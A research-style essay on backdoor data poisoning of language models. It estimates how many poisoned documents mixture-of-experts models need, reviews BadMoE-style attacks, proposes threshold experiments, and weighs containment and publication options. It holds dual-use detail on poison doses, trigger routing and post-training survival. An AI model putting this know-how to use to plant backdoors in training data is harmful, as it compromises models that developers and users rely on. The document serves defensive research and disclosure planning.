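| Dilution exponent b | Even routing (c = 1/32) | Always the same experts (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 documents | 250 documents |
| 0.2 | 4,000 documents | 125 documents |
| 1 (a fixed poison rate) | 250 documents | 8 documents |

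An MoE model could be easier to poison than a dense one, or much harder, depending on the routing. I expect the 8,000 figure to be too high, because it is based on the assumption that the routed experts have to learn the backdoor. The 17 billion parameters that process every token could learn some or all of it, and the routing would then matter much less.

Evidence on routing gives some support to the concentrated case. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran the same batch of ordinary web text through MoE models during training and recorded each token's highest-scoring expert. In their smallest models, a tenth of the way through training, about 60% of tokens kept the same expert between checkpoints. In the second half of training, over 90% did. A trigger that appears late in training would therefore probably keep going to the same experts, at least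 in the same context. Poison from the first tenth of training might train experts that no longer receive the trigger by the end.

The poison's concentration in particular experts also depends on the planted output and on the surrounding text, which affects a token's representation and therefore its route. Gibberish varies, so its tokens may go to many more experts than those of a fixed command, which are the same every time. Developers train routers to spread work across experts, but a few hundred documents would hardly affect the overall balance even if they all used the same experts.

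Lockwood's *deepseek v4 pro* reports that the first three layers of DeepSeek's V4-Pro use hash routing, a fixed rule that usually assigns experts by the token's identity alone. A fixed trigger would therefore always reach the same experts in those layers. The model has 384 routed experts per layer, with six active per token, so if routing were uniform, each expert would receive only about 6,600 of the 420,000 poisoned tokens.

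### Memorisation follows total parameters

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained dense and MoE models to memorise invented phone books with between 100,000 and 3 million entries. They recorded the largest book from which each model could recall at least 90% of the numbers tested. The size of that book depended on total parameters, even when only two of 64 experts were active. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. Success at finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points depended more on active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

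They found a similar split after pretraining models on 63 billion tokens of real text. Scores on factual questions followed total parameters, but on common-sense and mathematics questions the MoE models did worse than dense models of the same total size. Above 159 million parameters, the MoE models also had a larger gap between their accuracy on mathematics problems from the training data and on new ones. This result is more relevant to poisoning than the phone-book result, because the models trained on the mathematics problems only once but on the phone books up to 15 times.

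Jha and colleagues tested repetition directly by training models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion in total, on fixed-length datasets containing less and less unique text. The smallest dense models could train on the same text eight times with little harm, but MoE models with as many active parameters began to perform worse at four. By 32 repetitions, the MoE models were worse than the dense ones. Total parameters again predicted the effect best.

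If backdoors behave like memorised text, N in the threshold formula should be closer to the total parameter count, and a large MoE model may need fewer poisoned documents than its active size suggests. This evidence is indirect because the phone-book task measures how much a model can store, whereas K\* is the minimum number of examples it needs to learn one rule. The models in the repetition experiments also trained on all their data many times, but poisoned documents may differ from one another and appear once each.

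It is also unclear whether settled routing causes the extra memorisation. Adding random noise to the router's input had no clear effect on overfitting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced overfitting substantially, but Jha and colleagues don't think it did so by changing the routing. They suspect that what each expert learns matters more than which tokens it receives.

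### Backdoors in existing MoE models

Two teams have planted backdoors in MoE models, both by modifying models that others had pretrained. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BADMOE*, fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B on data that was 1% poison. They chose triggers that the existing router would send to rarely used experts and then altered those experts. The attack succeeded on more than 98% of triggered inputs for most combinations of model and task.

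Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, fine-tuned versions of Switch Transformer, QwenMoE and DeepSeekMoE at a poison rate of 50%. They restricted triggered inputs to a selected group of experts and reached success rates of up to 100%.

In both studies, routing changed under the trigger because the attackers designed it to. Neither study shows where a router would send a trigger the model learned only from scattered pretraining documents. An attacker who can only post text on the web can't inspect the router or choose which experts to alter.

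Before imposing their own routing, Zhao and colleagues found that during fine-tuning on poisoned data, the gradients of the most sensitive experts soon became consistent on triggered examples but kept fluctuating on clean ones. Some experts may therefore specialise in a trigger even without imposed routing, although the poison rate was far higher than any in pretraining.

Wang and colleagues also derive a limit that supports the role of c in the calculation above. The direct change in a layer's output is at most Γ × m, where m is the total router weight on the altered experts and Γ is the largest change in any one expert's output. Even an expert that poison has changed greatly therefore has little direct effect on triggered inputs that rarely reach it.

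Both teams kept the poison rate fixed in their main experiments and did not vary the number of poisoned examples against model size or the amount of clean data. Their results show that MoE models can carry backdoors, but not how many poisoned examples are needed or how that number scales.

### One MoE model and two dense ones

Measuring the threshold requires training an MoE model alongside two dense models, one matching its active parameter count and the other its total. A manageable experiment would use an MoE model with 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters, roughly the size of OLMoE, with eight of 64 experts active per token. The dense models would have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. All three would train on the same 140 billion tokens, including the poisoned documents, in the same order.

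At the prices assumed for full runs, each of the two cheaper models would cost about $1,200 and the 7-billion-parameter dense model about $8,200. MoE models often use hardware less efficiently, so the true cost of the MoE model would be higher. The team can plant several backdoors in each run, as in the dense programme, but must repeat the interference tests because different triggers may share experts. The team also needs to include doses of about 960 and 1,920 documents, because routing spread evenly across experts could raise the threshold eightfold.

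The table gives K₅₀ for each model, assuming 150 documents for the larger dense model and, except in the last row, an exponent a of 0.2 for model size.

| Dense, 1 billion | MoE, 1 billion active of 7 billion | Dense, 7 billion | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 220 | 150 | Active parameters set the threshold |
| 220 | 150 | 150 | Total parameters set the threshold |
| 220 | Far above 220, up to about 1,800 | 150 | Routing divides the poison among experts |
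| 220 | Well below 150 | 150 | The experts need less poison than a dense model of either size, perhaps because each sees less clean text |
| 150 | 150 | 150 | Neither count matters over this range |

An eightfold rise would be easy to see. It would be harder to tell whether active or total parameters set the threshold, because the two predictions, 220 and 150, are only about one dose step apart. The team would need many more seeds to separate them. It could also keep the active size fixed and increase the number of experts, as Jelassi and colleagues and Jha and colleagues did. Going from 64 experts to 256 would raise the total to about 28 billion parameters. K₅₀ would then stay at 220 if active parameters set the threshold, fall to about 115 if total parameters do, and rise to as much as 7,000 if routing divides the poison evenly.

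The team can't tell from the thresholds alone why the models differ, so it should also log the routing. For every poisoned document, it records which experts process the trigger and the planted output in each layer, and with what weights. After training, it runs triggered prompts through the model and calculates c from the experts those prompts use. With eight of 64 experts active, c would be about 12.5% for even routing and 100% for fully concentrated routing. Logging the routing of some equally rare but harmless phrases would show whether the trigger's routing is unusual.

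A high threshold with c near 12.5% would support the idea that the poison had been spread too thinly. If c were near 100% instead, the team would have to look for another cause of the high threshold, such as the learning rate. The best training settings for an MoE model may differ from those for a dense one, so the team should run all three models with the same settings and then repeat some runs with the best settings for each.

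A low threshold with c near 12.5% would suggest that the backdoor was mostly in the parameters that process every token. The team could check this by switching off the experts that the trigger activates most and, in a separate run, other experts that are equally active. If the backdoor still worked in both cases while the model otherwise wrote normally, the routed experts probably weren't essential to it.

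Continued pretraining of an open MoE model would be a less complete test. By a late checkpoint, most of the routing has probably settled, so the trigger may reach the same experts from its first appearance. In a full run, some of the poison arrives while the routing is still changing, so the threshold could be higher.

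## Running and publishing the experiments safely

All of these designs, for both dense and mixture-of-experts models, are meant to produce a working backdoor in a large model and a numerical result that might be useful to an attacker. The model and its poisoned documents could do harm if they spread. Publishing the result can't be undone, and it could do harm even if the team kept the model private indefinitely or deleted every file, because it might persuade somebody to try the attack.

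### Harmless behaviours and what they miss

Gibberish, language switching and writing in capital letters are good behaviours to test because they do little damage if a model leaks. But they may not predict how much poison is needed for the behaviours people worry about. An agent's hidden command needed far more poison than gibberish did, and a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests also has to survive safety training. A team could find that 250 documents are enough for gibberish at 70 billion parameters and still not know whether poison could get round a large model's safety training.

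Harmless stand-ins can narrow the gap. The team could post-train its model to refuse harmless requests, such as questions about gardening, and plant a backdoor that lifts the refusal. Like a real safety bypass, the backdoor would have to survive training that contradicts it, but it would unlock only gardening advice.

In experiments on agents, the planted command could print a fixed line of text. Hu and colleagues used a command that downloads and runs a script, but they scored the attack by searching the text of each response, so they didn't need to run the command. If an experiment needs a web address, it should be one that nobody can register, because whoever controls the address decides what a backdoored agent downloads.

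Harmless stand-ins are less useful when the harm depends on the model's skill. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poison can teach a coding agent to insert subtle flaws suited to each program it edits. A backdoor that adds the same harmless comment to every program wouldn't answer that, because the model only has to reproduce a fixed string. Testing it requires vulnerable code, so the experiment should use only small models and isolated machines. Reinforcement learning for any poisoned agent also needs isolated machines, because the agent runs real commands while it trains.

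### Keeping the poison contained

If a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to backdoor a model of any size, even a small leak of the researchers' files could be dangerous. The design for full runs uses about 12,000 poisoned documents, of which 3,000 teach a single backdoor. If a crawler found a public copy, all 3,000 could end up in someone else's training data, twelve times as many as the 13-billion-parameter models needed to learn the gibberish backdoor. The team should therefore store the documents off the public web and keep a record of who has copies.

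Researchers often put a unique marker in test data so that developers can find it and filter it out. In this experiment, the marker would appear in every poisoned document and nowhere else, so the model might learn it as a second trigger. The team should keep the marker in the stored files and remove it just before training. The team can also give developers a list of hashes, short fingerprints computed from each document, which identify exact copies without revealing the text. Developers couldn't use these hashes to find edited or partial copies.

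Publications can also contaminate training data. Anthropic printed its trigger in the post about the 2025 study, so any later crawl that includes the post will contain the trigger in ordinary prose. New experiments should use different triggers, because that one no longer appears only in poisoned text.

The team also shouldn't let anyone train another model on text written by a poisoned model. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues used number lists containing no German to plant a backdoor that made Qwen3-8B answer in German, so reading such text would not reveal the danger.

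Researchers who work on detecting backdoors need models known to contain one, so withholding the weights of every poisoned model would hinder their work. A label in the name and documentation warns people who download the original, but it can disappear once somebody fine-tunes the model and uploads it under a new name. Losing the label matters more for a model that people would want to use. A 600-million-parameter model has little practical value, so the team could release it with a clear label. A fully trained 70-billion-parameter model could end up in real products, so the team should let outside researchers test it on the team's own computers instead of giving them the weights.

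### Test triggers in a deployed model

A developer who plants test triggers in a commercial model rather than a separate research model has to keep the triggers secret for as long as people use the model, which could be indefinitely if the weights are public.

Using long random strings as triggers would make them practically impossible to guess or type by accident. The developer can also publish a hash of the full trigger list before training starts. An auditor who later receives the list can use the hash to confirm that the developer hasn't changed it, for example by dropping triggers that worked too well.

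The secret trigger could still leak through the model itself. A model trained on hundreds of documents containing the same string may reproduce it when prompted for unusual text. An outsider may not need the exact string, since some of the poisoned Pythia models switched language when given a similar but wrong trigger.

The choice of triggered behaviour also matters more in deployment. Gibberish could interrupt an agent halfway through moving files, while an unexpected switch to French is easy to notice and less likely to break the task. The developer should tell customers that the model contains test triggers, even if it keeps the strings secret, because a customer who discovered one without warning would have good reason to wonder what else the developer had not disclosed.

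### The case Souly and colleagues made for publishing

In their ethics statement, Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their paper could make attacks more likely. They argue that the benefits outweigh this risk, but several of their reasons would be weaker for a frontier-scale result.

They point out that they did not show a complete attack, because they did not demonstrate a backdoor that survives realistic post-training. Researchers running a larger study couldn't make this argument if they measured success after the last training stage, as advised, and the backdoor worked. The larger study would still not show how an attacker gets documents past crawlers and filters. But Hu and colleagues cite Graf and colleagues' work as evidence that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines, so a reader could assemble much of the attack from separate papers.

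Souly and colleagues also note that their attack was already in the literature. The attack used in a larger run would be too, but publishing the run would reveal that it works at that scale. Few attackers can afford to test this themselves on a frontier model, since a single Chinchilla-optimal run at 70 billion parameters costs about $820,000 by the earlier estimate. A published experiment would give them the result without that expense.

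How much this would help depends on what deters attackers now. Uncertainty about the exact number of poisoned documents needed is probably a weak deterrent, because documents are easy to produce. Hu and colleagues had a language model write theirs, and each main run contained about half a million. An attacker who doesn't know whether the threshold is 250 or 700 can post 3,000. Uncertainty about whether the backdoor survives post-training should deter attackers more, because extra documents may not help if post-training removes it.

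Withholding the 2025 study's code and data gave only modest protection against misuse, because the paper and Anthropic's post both describe how the team built the poisoned documents. A competent programmer could write similar code from that description. A team that wants to keep a method private has to leave it out of its publications as well as withhold the code.

The main argument for openness is that an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before training, and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. The argument is sound but incomplete, because inspection is hard at scale. In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the original length make up about one token in 36 million. A developer who finds them after training may have to repeat an expensive run, and one who has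 released the weights can't recall them. Anybody who reads the new result can also post poisoned documents before the next crawl.

Anthropic adds that attackers were already limited mainly by access to training data, not by the number of documents they could write. For example, an attacker sure of getting one page into the dataset could make it longer. This supports publishing the count, though the 72 models did not test whether one very long page works as well as 250 separate documents. In the Pythia runs, poison concentrated in a few batches was less efficient than the same amount spread over many.

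The count is useful to defenders because it tells them how good a filter has to be. If an attacker posts M documents and the filter removes a share q of them, the attack fails when

M × (1 − q) < K\*

q > 1 − K\*/M

If the threshold is 250, a filter has to remove more than 90% of 2,500 posted documents, or more than 99% of 25,000. If the threshold is 700, it has to remove more than 72% of the 2,500. Developers can't set a sensible target without some idea of K\*, which is a better reason to publish a frontier-scale result than the claim that it would teach attackers nothing.

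### Two other approaches to release

Hu and colleagues made their code public in October 2026, although their backdoor survived post-training. They also report which style of poisoned document best survives post-training and which kind of trigger gives filters the least to detect. Souly and colleagues had defended their own paper partly on the grounds that they showed no lasting attack and released no code. Neither point applies to Hu and colleagues' paper, whose main text also has no ethics statement. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both papers, so the difference doesn't simply reflect two groups with opposite views on openness.

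Hu and colleagues come closest to discussing ethics in a section on what developers should do. They recommend preferring trusted sources and screening for poison, but warn that filters would need near-perfect recall. They have more confidence in checking an agent's commands before they run, by isolating the agent, restricting it to approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. These defences work whatever the trigger is, and developers can use the released code to test them. That is a reasonable case for releasing the code, but Hu and colleagues don't weigh it against the help the code might give an attacker.

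Carlini had also led the 2023 study of attacks on web-scale datasets. His team found ways to change what a dataset would contain when somebody collected it. IEEE Spectrum explained that moderators could undo a malicious Wikipedia edit after a snapshot had already saved it. The team notified the maintainers of each affected dataset and recommended low-overhead defences, such as publishing hashes so that users could tell whether a file had changed.

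That approach is harder to apply to a threshold count. A dataset's maintainer can repair a specific weakness in it, but no single repair would stop models from learning a rule from 250 examples. A team could still warn developers about a particular document design and help them search for it.

### From 13 billion parameters to "any AI model"

Anthropic titled its post "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size", although the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters. The Oxford group that two of the co-authors belong to announced the paper with a similar phrase, "regardless of model size or training data volume". Both statements go further than the evidence, and Anthropic says lower down in its post that the trend may not hold for larger models. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* was more careful, giving the range of model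 sizes and saying the results suggest that attacks "may be easier than previously believed".

AND Magazine's *Why We Should Be Worried About AI* claimed that 250 documents can "permanently corrupt any AI model" and named GPT-5, Claude and Gemini as exposed. It also quoted a line about untraining being impossible that does not appear in Anthropic's post. In the paper, further clean training weakened the language-switching backdoor, which contradicts the claim that the corruption is permanent. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* listed Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models that produced gibberish, but Souly and colleagues had only fine-tuned those two, with different backdoors.

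Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* reported the same material carefully, quoting Anthropic's warnings about both larger models and more complex behaviours. Although researchers can't control headlines, they can put the largest model size they tested in their paper's title.

At least one campaign appears to have drawn on the study. In January 2026, Futurism reported the launch of Poison Fountain, which tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted data. Red Hot Cyber traced the idea largely to Anthropic's research and wrote that the campaign's supporters saw the finding as confirmation that modern AI is easy to subvert. This evidence is second-hand, because both outlets relied on a story in The Register. The Croatian news site 24sata also connected the two in *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, but as its own observation. It noted that artists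 had also been using a poisoning tool called Nightshade, so the study may have given campaigners a memorable number more than a new idea.

Poison Fountain serves pages with faulty code to make models worse in general. The 250-document result doesn't really support that aim, because those documents affected a model only when the trigger appeared. In the agent experiment, even a dose of 0.1% left the pretrained models' average benchmark score within one percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. General damage seems to depend on the poison rate, as Halder and colleagues found, and a few hundred pages are a negligible share of a frontier dataset.

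The wider movement has grown since. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reported that one Reddit group had 46,000 members in August, seven months after it began. Its best-known success was making DuckDuckGo's AI search summary report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on current web pages, so this may not have involved training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, also from August, covers the movement without mentioning the 250-document study. The author worries most about specialised systems in hospitals and banks, which often use narrower datasets and fewer security checks.

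Other writers have used the figure in a political argument. SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* reprinted an article from The Conversation that repeats the claim about "AI models of any size". The article warns that people who poison data might face penalties under British or American computer-misuse laws. A frontier-scale confirmation would probably attract similar attention, so it would be important for the announcement to explain that a hidden trigger is different from general sabotage.

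### Who should learn what

The possible findings differ in who would benefit from them.

| Finding | Use to an attacker | Use to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the count grows with model size or clean text | Shows whether a small campaign against a large model is worth trying | Shows whether scale gives any protection |
| Exact thresholds for harmful behaviours | Gives the smallest campaign likely to work, which is also the hardest to notice | Sets a target for filters |
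| Document designs that survive post-training | Supplies the most difficult part of the attack | Provides realistic material for testing filters and post-training |
| Detection results | Reveals which documents or triggers escape | Shows which methods deserve investment |

The first of these is the easiest to justify publishing. If the count grows steeply, publishing that result would discourage attackers, and if it doesn't, every developer needs to know. A poison design that survives post-training is much harder to justify publishing, because an attacker can copy it at once while developers may need months to respond.

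Full publication would include the code, the poisoned documents and the outcome of every run, giving other researchers the best chance of finding mistakes. The fitting error in the Chinchilla paper, for example, would have been easier to find if the original data had been public. But researchers can publish the outcomes without the documents. A table of each run's size, training text, dose, learning rate, seed and success rate would let anybody refit the curve, and it contains nothing an attacker could post on a website.

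**Publication without recipes** means releasing that table and the evaluation methods but not the documents or the software that writes them. This protects very little in the case of gibberish, because such documents are easy to invent. It protects more when the document design is itself the discovery. However, readers can't check whether some peculiarity of the documents produced the result. The team could partly address this by reporting the documents' average length and how much they vary, and by letting a few outside researchers inspect them.

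**Staged disclosure** gives developers the details before the public gets them. It makes sense if developers can use the time, for example to search stored datasets for similar documents or to add a new test before releasing a model. But somebody has to decide whom to tell. A short list of large companies would leave out universities and smaller firms, which may have weaker filters, while a long list would probably leak. The delay also needs a fixed end date so that it doesn't become permanent.

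**Sharing with government institutes** has a precedent, since UK AISI helped to run the 2025 study. An institute could hold the exact thresholds for harmful behaviours and pass warnings to several competing developers. Regulators could use the figures too. The EU's AI Act requires appropriate measures against data poisoning, according to the article that SoylentNews reprinted, and regulators can't easily judge which measures are appropriate without knowing how little poison is enough to compromise a model. But outsiders can't check a confidential result, and an institute can't repair a company's dataset. UK AISI chose to publish in 2025, to raise awareness and encourage developers to protect their models.

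For the full runs proposed here, the team should publish the trend and the run-by-run results for harmless behaviours, regardless of the outcome. It should share any harmful-behaviour thresholds and any new document design that survives post-training with developers and institutes first, and set a date for publishing a general account. The team should include these commitments in the registration before the first large run, before anyone knows whether the results will be reassuring.
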